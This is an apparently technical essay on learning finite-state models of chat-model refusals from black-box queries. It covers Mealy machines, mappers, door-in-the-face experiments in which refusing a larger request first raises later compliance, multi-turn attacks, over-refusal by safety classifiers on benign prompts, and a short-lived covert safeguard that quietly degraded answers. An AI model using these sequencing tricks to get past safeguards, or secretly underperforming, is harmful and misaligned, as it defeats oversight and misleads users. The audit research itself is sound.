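# Learning a finite-state model of a chat model's refusals from black-box queries

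## Refusals, turns and finite-state machines

Automata learning methods infer how an unknown system behaves by sending it sequences of inputs and recording the outputs. The result is a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and specifies the output and next state for each state and input. Dana Angluin set out the basic scheme in 1987, and engineers have since applied it mostly to software that follows a fixed protocol. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) lists, among other results, security flaws in implementations of TLS, which encrypts web traffic, and violations of the standard in implementations of SSH, which handles remote logins.

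Chat models are a less obvious target for automata learning. A refusal here is any reply that withholds what the user asked for, whether the model or a separate safety filter produced it. As Jordan observes in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard benchmarks label single prompts with no conversation before them. But a user can keep typing after a refusal, and the next reply may depend on the earlier conversation. The open questions are whether automata learning could recover a small, approximate machine for that dependence from messages and replies alone, and whether the machine would be useful to an auditor.

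### The transcript as memory

An application usually sends messages to a chat model and receives replies through a programming interface (an API). By default, no conversation state carries over from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, so the caller sends the full conversation again with each request, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". The transcript, or history, consists of all the user and assistant messages so far. Once the tester fixes the model version, the standing instructions and the sampling settings, the reply is a random function of the transcript, since the same transcript can produce different replies on different runs.

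If a model refuses a request at turn five that it would have granted at turn one, the cause must be either chance or the earlier turns. Automata learning assumes that queries do not affect one another, so the tester needs a way to reset the system between them. Frohme's (2019) thesis, *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, is about using fewer resets, because on simulated phones and embedded devices a reset can mean a slow restart. With a chat model, starting a new conversation is a perfect reset, because the new transcript carries no trace of earlier conversations. The tester then only has to send the messages needed to bring the conversation back to where it was.

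Some API features are exceptions because they keep state between requests. Anthropic offers message threads, still in beta, in which the API keeps the conversation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also describes an option to pass refused requests to a second model. After such a handover, the API stores for about an hour which model served the conversation, identifying the conversation by a hash of its opening part. A tester who replays the same opening with this option on may therefore end up questioning a different model, which leaving the option off avoids. A reset also does not protect against updates, because eight of the nine model names that Jordan tested point to whatever version the provider currently runs.

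### Mealy machines and what counts as a state

A transcript grows with every turn, so it never repeats. A finite-state machine can describe a chat model only if many different transcripts have the same effect on later replies.

Frohme explains the idea with a coffee machine. The user can fill the water tank, insert a pod, press the button or clean the machine. Pressing the button makes coffee if the water and pod are both in place, and otherwise breaks the machine permanently. Adding the water and pod in either order leaves the machine in the same state, and nothing the user does afterwards can reveal which came first.

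The usual formal model for such systems is the Mealy machine. It consists of a finite set of states *Q*, a start state *q*₀, a finite set of inputs *I*, a finite set of outputs *O*, and two functions. For a state *q* and an input *i*, the transition function δ(*q*, *i*) gives the next state and the output function λ(*q*, *i*) gives the output. To predict the response to a sequence, one starts at *q*₀ and applies both functions to each input in turn. Applying a Mealy machine to a chat model requires translating between text and symbols. An input class is a group of user messages that the learner treats as one symbol, such as "borderline request". An output label is the symbol for a reply, such as "comply" or "refuse". The mapper turns each input class into a real message and each real reply into an output label.

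The Myhill–Nerode theorem gives the condition for two histories to lead to the same state. Two histories *u* and *v* are equivalent if every further input sequence *z* produces the same outputs after *u* as after *v*. If some *z* produces different outputs, it is a distinguishing suffix, and the two histories lead to different states. Under the theorem, which Mascherbauer and Aichernig state for systems with yes-or-no answers, a finite machine exists exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. The idea also applies to Mealy machines.

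A state in this sense is a set of histories, so a chat model can be "in" a state without any neuron or hidden flag corresponding to it. The definition can also be made coarser. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) defines equivalence relative to a chosen set of input sequences. This suits conversations, because an auditor who cares about the next ten turns can treat two histories as one state even if the model's responses would differ at turn two hundred.

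Real models can respond differently to the same request depending on the conversation before it. In Jordan's experiment, every trial was a fresh conversation that ended with the same request, in this case for a hedged negative opinion about a class of institutions. There were 60 such requests, each run ten times. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when the request came first, 10.8% after a harmless question on the same topic, and 65.8% after it had refused a larger version of the request. The final request thus acts as a distinguishing suffix, though it separates the histories by their probabilities of compliance rather than by a fixed answer.

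### A three-state example

The definitions are easier to check by hand on an invented system, which is simpler than any real one. Its input classes are b (benign request), g (borderline request) and h (plainly disallowed request), and its output labels are C (comply) and R (refuse). Each table cell below gives the output and then the next state.

| State | b | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (start) | C, stay | C, stay | R, go to Wary |
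| Wary | C, go to Open | R, stay | R, go to Locked |
| Locked | C, stay | R, stay | R, stay |

In the Open state, the system answers both benign and borderline requests. A disallowed request moves it to Wary, where it also refuses borderline requests until a benign message returns it to Open. A second disallowed request in Wary moves it to Locked, where it refuses borderline requests permanently. Nine table cells, one for each combination of state and message type, determine the replies in every possible conversation, including all 59,049 input sequences of ten turns.

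A single g distinguishes Open from Wary because it gets C in Open and R in Wary. Wary and Locked are harder to tell apart because any single message gets the same label in both states: C for b, and R for g or h. A b returns Wary to Open but leaves Locked unchanged, so a g sent next gets C if the model started in Wary and R if it started in Locked. The shortest distinguishing suffix is therefore b followed by g, and every longer one contains that pair. From a fresh start, h b g gives R C C, whereas h h b g gives R R C R. A benchmark of single prompts would reveal only the top row of the table, and exactly one of the 81 possible four-turn sequences exposes Locked.

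Locked has a rough counterpart in a real product. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers cuts off a reply, the caller must remove the offending turn, rephrase it, or clear the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that continuing without doing so "will result in continued refusals". That sounds harsher than Locked, where benign requests still get answers. The example matches real models poorly in other respects. Opus 5 became more compliant after a refusal in Jordan's trials, not less, and a harmless opening question lowered compliance on all nine models, while b in Open changes nothing.

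### Queries and the learner's loop

The learner can make two kinds of query. An output query returns the system's output for a given input sequence from a fresh start. It is usually called a membership query when the output is only yes or no. An equivalence query checks whether the learner's proposed machine, called the hypothesis, matches the system on every input sequence. If it doesn't, the query returns a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the hypothesis and the system give different outputs. Fica and Otop (2025) describe a version in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* in which the learner keeps one representative history for each state found so far and a list of suffixes for telling histories apart. It builds a hypothesis from output queries, tests it with an equivalence query, uses any counterexample to extend its two lists, and repeats until there are no more counterexamples.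 In the example above, it must eventually collect hh as a history and bg as a suffix.

Output queries are straightforward to run on a chat model, but no procedure can answer equivalence queries for an arbitrary black box. Frohme explains that, in practice, testers run many output queries instead and hope that these will reveal any disagreement.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig give a computer-checked proof for the yes-or-no case. If the answers are all consistent with some finite machine and every counterexample is genuine, learning ends and the learned machine is never larger than the smallest correct one. Guaranteeing that the learned machine is correct also requires a truthful answer to the equivalence query. An auditor with imperfect tests may therefore get a machine with too few states, such as one without Locked, but not one with too many. This guarantee depends on consistent answers, which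 a chat model that samples its replies does not give.

All of this is active learning, in which the learner chooses its own queries. Passive learning is limited to the sequences in recorded conversations.

### What would count as an answer, and how much evidence exists

The learned machine should be small enough to read and should predict the labels in conversations the learner never saw. It has to predict better than a one-state machine, which is the smallest possible but ignores history. It should also beat a model that uses only the previous reply, and work on related behaviours suggests that this is the harder test. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) predicts whether a language model's conversations reach agreement. A constant probability had nearly twice the error of a two-state model that uses the previous turn, and using two previous turns brought hardly any further gain. In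 *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which studies companion chatbots, a model that used the chatbot's previous action did better on held-out dialogues than every model that used only the current situation.

So one turn of memory captures a good deal, at least for those behaviours. It would not be enough for the invented example, where the last reply is C after both the input b and the inputs h h b, but a following g gets C in one case and R in the other.

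As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study that runs active automata learning end to end on a chat model's refusals, though there are a few related studies. The closest is *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them, to refusals in simulated conversations with three open-weight models. The chain has two states, "refused" and "did not refuse". On SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, a refusal followed a refusal with probability 0.90, and a non-refusal followed a non-refusal with probability 0.67. These probabilities add up to 1.57, whereas they would add up to 1 if history made no difference.

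That figure probably overstates the effect of history, because the conversations placed similar questions next to each other, and two similar questions may both draw refusals regardless of their order. When Simhi and colleagues held the question fixed and varied only what came before it, on a single model and a restricted set of questions, the corresponding sum was about 1.17 on SORRY-Bench and 1.05 on Do-Not-Answer, a second set of requests that models should decline. Some dependence therefore remains, but much less. The chain also has no input classes, so it averages over whatever the user asked next and cannot represent a rule such as "a benign message restores the starting condition". Turns before the last one still had a small influence, which suggests that two states are too few.

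Automata learning proper has been applied to language-model agents, but not to their refusals. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 runs of a security-testing agent on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, used a language model to sort the agent's actions and observations into categories, and applied Alergia, a passive learning algorithm. Alergia merges histories that have similar continuations, which is the Myhill–Nerode idea applied to frequencies. The resulting automata describe the agent and its environment together, and the sequences used for learning were not selected by the algorithm.

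Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, come closer to the conditions of an outside audit. Their tool can only start a fresh session with a customer-service agent and send it messages, and it chooses its own conversations. For an airline agent, it produced a graph of 46 activities and 54 transitions. But each node stands for the kind of reply the agent has just given, so two histories that end in the same kind of reply share a node even when the agent would treat the next request differently after each. In the invented example, the method would merge Open with Locked after a benign message.

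In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), Lee sorts the model's replies in one 86-turn conversation into normal performance, refusal and talk about the model's own role. The case study suggests that refusals cluster around particular subjects. But with a single conversation and no resets, it cannot separate the effect of the subject from the effect of earlier turns.

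## How earlier turns change what a chat system will do

Jordan's experiment keeps the final request fixed and varies what comes before it. In August 2026 it covered nine production models, five from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI and Google. It borrows a technique that social psychologists call "door in the face", in which a person who has just turned down a large request becomes more likely to grant a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment, compliance rose from 16.7% to 50.0%.

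A chat product has classifiers and routing rules around the model, and these can also depend on the conversation history. Anthropic documents some of those rules in enough detail to write them as a state machine.

### Four histories before the same request

The 60 requests for negative opinions about institutions, such as airlines or advertising agencies, follow one template. Jordan sent each request after four different histories:

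- nothing at all, so that the request is the whole conversation;
- a neutral factual question about the same institutions, which the model answers;
- a larger version of the same request, which demands a ranking of every member of the class, a statement that the ranking is objectively correct, and a remark that anyone who disagrees is a fool or brainwashed;
- the larger version of some other request, on a different topic.

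The model's own reply to the first message stays in the transcript, and the small request follows with no connecting text. Ten runs of each request make 600 conversations for each combination of model and history. A reply counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it that way. Opus 5 had refused each request at least once in four screening runs. Jordan measured the direct compliance rate again after screening so that the screening could not inflate the gain.

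The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model complied with the small request.

| Model | Direct | After a benign question | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 37.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
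| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

The figures for unrelated requests come from a separate comparison with its own direct baseline. That baseline was within 2.1 points of the one shown for every model.

Asking for the larger version of a request first raises compliance on four Anthropic models and lowers it on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are too small to distinguish from chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro comply at similar rates when asked directly. Asking for the larger version first made Opus 5 more compliant and Gemini 3.1 Pro less compliant on 29 of the 60 items, and the reverse happened on none. Both models received the same requests, so the difference comes from the models rather than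 the choice of requests.

An unrelated refusal raises compliance on only two models, Opus 5 (by 16.8 points) and Opus 4.5 (by 10.7). It makes no clear difference on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and it lowers compliance significantly on the other five, by between 11.8 and 30.5 points. Some of that drop may come from the change of subject rather than the refusal. Testing this would require a history with a harmless question on an unrelated topic, which Jordan says the design lacks.

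On all nine models, the small request is granted more often after a larger version of itself than after a larger version of a different request. The advantage ranges from 0.7 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.8 points on Sonnet 5, and it is significant on seven models. So the relation between the two requests matters, even on models where any earlier refusal lowers compliance overall.

### How many states these histories need

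With the small request as the distinguishing suffix, Opus 5 needs four states for these four histories, because its rates of roughly 11%, 29%, 44% and 66% are far apart. Two states could be enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one for a fresh conversation and one for everything else, since its rate was below 2% after every history with an earlier turn. Haiku 4.5 seems to need three. These counts are lower limits, because another final request might separate histories that this one does not.

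The two-state chain that Simhi and colleagues fitted to open-weight models records only whether the model has refused before. A machine with only this memory would fail on Opus 5 because it would merge the related refusal with the unrelated one. It would also fail on Gemini 3.1 Pro because a harmless question with a normal answer lowers compliance just as much as a refusal does.

The input classes are also difficult to define, because "a smaller version of what the model just refused" describes a relation between two messages. If the classes describe messages only by topic, the machine needs a separate state for each topic the model could have refused. Jordan's items cover 35 classes of institution, so the machine would already be large. If the input classes include "retreat from the last refused request", one state may serve for all topics, but the mapper then has to store the last refused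 request.

The 65.8% in the table for Opus 5 is an average over two very different situations. Its replies to the large request were often partial, and both judges called them outright refusals in only 57.5% of conversations. Opus 5 granted the small request 42.3% of the time after an outright refusal and 97.0 to 98.3% of the time otherwise.

Part of that gap is a selection effect, because the requests that the model half-answers in their large form are probably ones it is more willing to answer anyway. When Jordan keeps only the refused conversations and compares each item with its own direct rate, there is still a gain of 33.7 points if every item counts equally and 27.0 if every conversation does. A Mealy machine has exactly one next state for each state and input, but here the same input from the same starting point leads to two different situations, and the first reply shows which one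 the conversation is in. To model this accurately, the machine would have to use both the message and the reply to determine the next state.

### Requests for something usable

The verdict requests are an unusual family, so Jordan also tested whether the pattern holds for refusals that public benchmarks provoke. This second experiment started from 7,664 prompts in ten benchmark suites. Six of the models received each prompt once, then received the prompts they had refused four more times, except those from the suites of harmful requests. Jordan tested only the prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, because only their refusal rates could either rise or fall. This left only 399 combinations of model and prompt, including 9 for GPT-5.6 sol and 144 for Haiku 4.5.

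On these prompts, refusing a larger version first did not significantly raise any model's compliance. The largest increase was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. Opus 5, which had gained 36.5 points on the verdict requests, lost 13.3. That estimate comes from 30 prompts with one conversation per history, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 33.3 points to a gain of 6.7. It is evidence that the large gain is absent, but not that the effect reverses. A benign opening question no longer lowered compliance, but an unrelated refusal still did on every model with at least 20 prompts.

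A small result in *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to steer open-weight models towards constructive refusals, is consistent with the weak effect of the benign question. One test placed a harmless question on the same topic before each plainly harmful request. An internal signal that marks the request as one to refuse was active in 93.0% of cases without the extra turn and 89.5% with it. The signal is part of the steering method, so these figures do not measure how often the model refused.

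Jordan explains the difference between the two sets by what a cooperative reply would give the user. The verdict requests are for a judgement. Of the refused benchmark requests that two classifying models sorted the same way, 91.7% are for something the user could put to use, such as a procedure, a script or a template. To test this, Jordan rewrote 265 requests of the second kind as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten versions in all four fresh attempts. If rewriting had changed nothing, the expected number would have been about 29.

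This is strong evidence that the kind of request matters more than the topic, at least outside the suites of harmful prompts, which the rewriting did not cover. It does not give the user a way around the refusal, since an explanation does not provide the script they wanted. There was no control paraphrase that changed the wording as much but still asked for the same thing, so some of the effect could come from the new wording.

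Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the policy it has just stated. If it declines to rank every airline because it would be guessing, it can still offer a hedged opinion without contradicting itself. If it declines to write something because the thing itself is objectionable, the same objection applies to a smaller version. This idea accounts for the pattern, but the main test of it was inconclusive. Before the main run, Jordan predicted that on Opus 5, refusals based on ignorance would give way and refusals based on principle would not. Two coding agents then agreed that 53 of the 60 verdict refusals were based on ignorance but did not agree that any were based on principle, so there was no second group to compare.

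If the explanation is right, a state should record what the model refused and on what ground, not just the label "refuse". The wording of a refusal may carry other clues. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of large requests with an offer to do something else. In a separate set of benchmark prompts, a smaller request had 5.3 times the odds of success if it fell within such an offer, but the association disappeared once Jordan took into account what the request asked for and whether the model had really refused the large one. Ignoring the offers may therefore do little harm, provided that the input classes distinguish requests for explanations and judgements from requests for usable material.

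These results cover only one model-written family of English requests and conversations with two user messages. They show that earlier turns affect what a model does and that the effect differs between models, but they don't show what happens over ten or fifty turns.

### Longer conversations

Evidence about longer conversations is thinner. Attackers have long exploited the dependence on history by building up over several turns to a request that the model would refuse at first. There is also evidence that an early refusal makes attacks less likely to succeed. Jordan cites earlier multi-turn tests in several languages in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the model's first reply was a refusal. That comparison is observational, so the conversations that began with a refusal may simply have contained more objectionable requests.

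*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) follows harmless requests over 20 turns. With the conversation kept in context, four models complied fully less often and refused more often as the turns went on. The paper's explanation is that replies drift away from what the test script expects and the deviations build up. But without the context, full compliance was generally even lower, and the rate of full refusals stayed about the same or fell slightly for three of the four models. Some of the rise in refusals over the 20 turns may therefore come from the order of the prompts. Each request came with at most the four preceding replies, which would suit a learner because nothing earlier could influence the answer directly.

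Lee's case study followed a much longer conversation, 86 turns in Korean with one commercial model in December 2025. Normal replies were the most common until about turn 30. After that, refusals and the model's remarks about its own role became more frequent, and towards the end these two alternated as the most common type of reply.

The three categories describe the reply the model has just given, so in automata terms they are output labels. To show that they are also states, someone would have to show that the model responds differently to the same next message depending on which category it is in, and nobody sent it the same next message twice. The subject also changed during the session. The model analysed the market for recruitment start-ups around turn 15, while the refusals that Lee examines, which concern the model's own provider, began around turn 40. The user pressed the model on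 its contradictions throughout. Lee also picked sessions in which an early refusal seemed to harden into a pattern, so this session was almost certain to show one.

Lee also describes the session mathematically, giving each turn *t* a hidden value *G*ₜ, the gap between the pressure to be cautious and the model's competence at the task. Leaving aside replies about the model's own role, the tendency to refuse is 1/(1 + exp(−β*G*ₜ)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the gap grows. The fitting procedure penalises large steps between *G*ₜ₋₁ and *G*ₜ, so the gap can change only gradually. Because 86 hidden values are fitted to 86 labels, the resulting curve can only redescribe the session, and Lee does not claim that it predicts anything.

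The idea that willingness to comply drifts along a continuous scale is still a serious rival to a finite-state model, because a machine with a few states can at best divide that scale into bands. A tester with API access could look for drift by copying a long transcript at, say, turns 20 and 70 and adding the same question to several copies of each. A third transcript, with 70 turns on harmless subjects, would show how much of any difference is due to length alone.

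### Refusals that the model did not write

The model itself wrote the refusals discussed so far. Jordan distinguishes two further layers in commercial systems, a classifier that stops a request before or during generation and a filter that checks the finished output. The API response's metadata shows which layer acted.

On the 7,664 benchmark prompts, the classifier for Opus 5 blocked 794 requests, about as many as the 790 that the model itself refused. Of the blocked requests, 517 came from sets that their makers label as benign. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of 1,319 harmless prompts that look unsafe, the classifier blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounts for 73.7% of what would be counted on this benchmark as over-refusal by Opus 5. Other systems had fewer blocks on the full set of prompts: 146 for GPT-5.6 sol, 38 and 19 for the two Gemini models,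 and none for Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini.

Anthropic's documentation suggests that classifier blocks also depend on the conversation history. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers review everything the model reads, not just the latest message. That includes files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Jordan, however, left blocks out of the door-in-the-face analysis on the ground that only written refusals can respond to the conversation, and Jordan's data don't measure how strongly blocking varies with the history.

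What happens after a block depends on the product. On the API, Anthropic returns an ordinary successful response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and by default does nothing else. The Claude apps rerun the blocked request on an Opus model, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are more capable than the Opus models, and their classifiers flag offensive cybersecurity, a large share of dual-use biology, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and the rest go to Opus 5. The app shows the user a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it.

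The conversation then stays on Opus, whatever the user asks next, unless the user selects Fable again by hand. Anthropic warns that the safeguards may switch it again if the original request is still in the conversation, and recommends editing that message first. If a user tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning, the system blocks the request without switching to another model. For users who have turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead of moving to Opus.

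A single safety flag can affect much of the work that follows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks. In 20.9% of trials, a safety refusal occurred and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% overall, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those safeguards.

### A machine with known transitions

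The switching rules are simple enough to write as a Mealy machine. The version below covers only cybersecurity, with automatic switching turned on. Each state specifies which model will receive the user's next message and whether the conversation still contains a flagged request. The user can send a benign message, send a request that Fable's classifier flags, select Fable, or edit out the flagged text. The last two actions produce no reply.

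| State | Benign message | Flagged request | Select Fable | Edit out flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, clean (start) | Fable answers, stay | Opus answers with notice, go to Opus, flagged | stay | stay |
| Opus, flagged | Opus answers, stay | Opus answers, stay | go to Fable, flagged | go to Opus, clean |
| Fable, flagged | Opus answers with notice, go to Opus, flagged | Opus answers with notice, go to Opus, flagged | stay | go to Fable, clean |
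| Opus, clean | Opus answers, stay | Opus answers, go to Opus, flagged | go to Fable, clean | stay |

Anyone who wants to try automata learning on a chat system could start here, because the right answer is available for comparison. Any single action has the same visible result in both Opus states, so a learner that looks only one step ahead will merge them. Selecting Fable and then sending a benign message separates them. Fable answers if the conversation is clean, and Opus answers with a notice if it is not. A learned machine with three states would not record that a request had been flagged.

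The output label has to include the name of the answering model. Opus answers the flagged request in this version, so a mapper that records only whether the user got an answer would give every reply the same label, and the machine would have only one state.

The table simplifies Anthropic's documentation, which says that the safeguards "may" cause another switch and that editing "often" helps, so some transitions have probabilities that nobody has published. Opus also has its own safeguards and can refuse. If the table included biology, a flagged request could move the conversation to Opus 5, and a later request about cybersecurity could move it to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic applies the same kind of switching to Opus 5. With three models and two kinds of flagged text, each present or absent, there are at most twelve combinations, so the machine is still small.

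The apps are awkward to test automatically, but a tester can build nearly the same system on the API. Anthropic's client library includes a component that retries a refused request on another model and then keeps the conversation on whichever model accepted it. The component stores that choice in an object on the tester's computer. The tester can replace the object and keep the transcript, which has the same effect as selecting Fable again, or replace both for a clean reset. Anthropic's servers can also do the switching, but this is less suitable because their record of the choice is only "best-effort" and the original model may come back at any time.

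Success here would show that the queries, labels and resets work together on a live system. It would be weaker evidence that they work for written refusals, where the tester has no published rules to compare against and the reply does not name the state that produced it.

### A safeguard without a visible output

Such tests could not at first detect one of Fable's safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the system card stated that requests for help with developing frontier language models would cause the system to quietly make the model less effective, rather than trigger a switch. The original passage, quoted at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), lists three methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations ("steering vectors"), and fine-tuning a small part of its weights. Anthropic expected the measure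 to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers and developers objected within hours, some calling it sabotage. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that Anthropic had apologised and would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would then go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. The system card of 11 June describes the new version of the safeguard, and the current help page lists Opus 5 as the replacement model for this topic.

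Anthropic's developer account explained why the company had chosen the hidden version: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Automata learning is a systematic form of such probing, and it depends on differences that show up in the output labels. Because a deliberately weakened answer still looks like an answer, a learner using labels such as "comply" and "refuse" would have grouped the flagged requests with ordinary ones, and no number of further queries would have corrected the mistake.

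To detect the hidden version, a tester would have needed a label for the quality of the work, comparison tasks of known difficulty, and some idea of which requests to try. If 0.03% of requests set off the safeguard, random sampling from ordinary traffic would have triggered it about once in 3,300 requests.

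## Turning conversations into symbols

Users can type anything into a chat window, and a model can reply in any words, but a learning algorithm needs short, fixed lists of input and output symbols, called alphabets. Researchers who applied automata learning to network protocols had the same problem. Aarts (2009) explains in *Inference and Abstraction of Communication Protocols* that the algorithms suit machines with small alphabets, whereas protocols have practically infinite sets of messages. The solution was to put a translator between the learner and the system. For a chat model, this translator is the mapper. A poor mapper can make the learned model include states that the chat model does not have, or omit states that it does have.

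### What the mapper does

Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues (2012), in *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*, credit the formal definition of a mapper to earlier work by Aarts, Jonsson and Uijen. Once an auditor has chosen the input classes and collected messages for each, the procedure for a chat model would run as follows:

1. The learner names an input class, such as g.
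2. The mapper picks a real message from that class, at random if there are several, and sends it with the transcript so far.
3. The model replies, and the mapper passes the matching output label to the learner.
4. When the learner asks for a reset, the mapper starts a new conversation and clears its own memory.

The mapper needs memory because the right symbol for a message can depend on what came before. Formally, it has a set of states *R*, a start state *r*₀, a function that updates the state after each message or reply, and a function abstr(*r*, *a*) that gives the symbol for message or reply *a* in state *r*.

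Aarts and colleagues illustrate this with a login system. A user registers a name and password once, then logs in with them. There are endless possible names and passwords, but the mapper stores the registered pair and so needs only four input symbols: register, correct login, wrong login and logout. No message counts as a correct login before registration, so if the learner selects that symbol too early, the mapper sends nothing and returns an "undefined" output.

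The class "retreat from the last refused request" could work the same way, with the mapper looking up a smaller version of the request it has stored. In a fresh conversation, no request has been refused yet, so the output would be "undefined".

### When one class hides two behaviours

Suppose class g in the invented three-state system contains two messages, g₁ and g₂. The system follows the table for g₁, answering it in Open and refusing it in Wary and Locked. It refuses g₂ in every state, and g₂ never changes the state.

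If the mapper picks between the two at random, a single g from a fresh start gives C on some runs and R on others. The system is deterministic, but its answers appear random to the learner. LearnLib, a widely used software library for automata learning, crashes when this happens, and Aarts and colleagues report that researchers in the early protocol studies repeatedly had to correct their mappers by hand. A learner designed for random answers would continue and record that the system complies with g half the time in Open, when it actually always complies with one message and always refuses the other.

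A mapper that alternates between g₁ and g₂ within a conversation, to avoid repeating a message, causes a different error. The sequence g g g now always gives C R C, so the learner infers that the first g changed the state. It splits Open into one state for an even number of earlier g's and another for an odd number. Wary splits as well, because a benign message leads back to Open, where the count matters again. Locked does not split, since the chat model refuses both messages permanently there. The learner ends up with five states instead of three, and repeating the queries cannot expose the mistake because the answers are the same every time.

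Making g₁ and g₂ separate classes fixes both problems and brings the machine back to three states, but it takes more queries. The learner must fill in 12 table cells instead of nine, and the number of possible ten-turn test sequences rises from 59,049 to 1,048,576.

Mixed classes also occur in real data. The 60 requests in Jordan's main experiment follow a single template, yet GPT-5.6 sol complied every time with 26 of them when asked directly. Its average compliance rate across all 60 was 58.8%, so it must have complied with the other 34 about 27% of the time, and a single class for all 60 would describe neither group accurately.

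A model can react differently to the same text depending on what surrounds it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small open-weight models on 1,652 factual paragraphs from judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, with and without a preface that invoked the court. In English, Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the paragraphs without the preface and 69.0% with it. In German, the preface made little difference (25.6% and 28.5%). Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3 8B refused at most 0.5% under any of these conditions. "Factual paragraph from a court judgment" would therefore be a good input class for Gemma and Qwen but a poor one for Llama, so an auditor can't assume that an alphabet that worked on one model will work on another.

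### Splitting classes during learning

Howar, Steffen and Merten automated the splitting in *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* (2011). Previously, every manual change to the mapper meant restarting the learning process.

Their learner picks one representative message for each class and uses only representatives in its output queries. If g₁ represents g, the learner finds the correct three-state machine for g₁. The problem appears only when a test uses another member of the class, such as g₂. The sequence h b g₂ gives R C R, but the machine predicts R C C. The algorithm then replaces the messages in the test with their representatives, one at a time from the left, and reruns the sequence after each replacement. The output changes when g₁ replaces g₂, so these two messages do not belong in the same class.

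Howar and colleagues call the evidence for a split a witness. It has the form (*p*, *c*|*c*′, *d*), where *p* is the sequence before the two messages *c* and *c*′, and *d* is the sequence after them. The last output after *p c d* differs from the last output after *p c*′ *d*. In the example, *p* is h b and *d* is empty. The suffix *d* is needed when two messages get the same reply but have different effects. For example, the model might answer a third message, g₃, in Open but then move to Wary. The sequence g₃ g₁ would then give C R, while g₁ g₁ gives C C, so only the second reply differs. A witness applies the idea of a distinguishing suffix to inputs instead of states. *Active Automata Learning* (Steffen, Howar and Isberner, 2012) describes the method as a two-dimensional extension of ordinary learning.

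To split the class, the algorithm tries its other members in the same position. Those that behave like g₂ form a new class, and the rest stay with g₁. Splitting a class of 50 messages once would take 48 further queries, not counting repeats. *Inferring Automata with State-Local Alphabet Abstractions* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2013) combines the method with classes that can differ from state to state, which could reduce the number of table cells the larger alphabet adds. In the example, g₁ and g₂ need separate symbols only in Open, so the table has 10 cells instead of 12.

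Howar and colleagues prove that their method makes no unnecessary splits, ending with the coarsest alphabet that refines the original one and makes the system deterministic. The proof assumes a deterministic system and perfect equivalence queries, and neither assumption holds for a chat model. Two messages with the same compliance rate will sometimes get different replies by chance. A learner that split on every such difference could continue until every message had its own class, so it would need to repeat queries before each split. MvnRepository, a catalogue of software libraries, lists an open-source implementation of the method with Howar and Frohme among its developers.

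### Choosing the input classes

Refinement needs an initial set of classes, and topic and severity are the obvious starting point. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 16 models. The rate of non-compliance was 95% for requests about violent crimes, but only 47% for requests for specialised advice. Topic therefore helps predict whether a model will comply, but the large differences within Jordan's single template show that topic alone is not enough.

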